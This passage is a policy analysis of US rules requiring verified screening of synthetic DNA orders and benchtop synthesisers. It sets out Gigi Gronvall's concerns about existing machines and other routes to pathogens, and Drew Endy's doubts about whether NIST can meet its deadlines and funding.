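The rule on benchtop synthesisers applies to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many machines are already in use and that people could still misuse them (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, citing *Science*). The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back. Like old 3D printers, these machines will eventually wear out. Some run on chemical kits that only the manufacturer sells, so the manufacturer could check its customers again when they reorder.

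Gronvall also worries that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA while other routes to a dangerous pathogen stay open. Germs exist in nature and in laboratory freezers, and the US Defense Department inadvertently shipped live anthrax bacteria to other laboratories for years. Laws such as the Federal Select Agent Program cover some of this material. She considers screening necessary but only one of many measures, and would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural epidemic. Supporters of the policy can accept all of this, because screening can still be worth its cost if it makes the easiest routes harder and leads the police to some of the people who try them. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress.

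He is less sure that NIST can do the work. Within months, it has to write the standards, build the list of dangerous sequences, verify the screeners and test the suppliers, and the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". A supplier cannot qualify without a verified screener, so a delay at NIST would also delay the approved list. If the list were still short in October 2027, officials would have to postpone the deadline or leave thousands of laboratories with few places to buy DNA.
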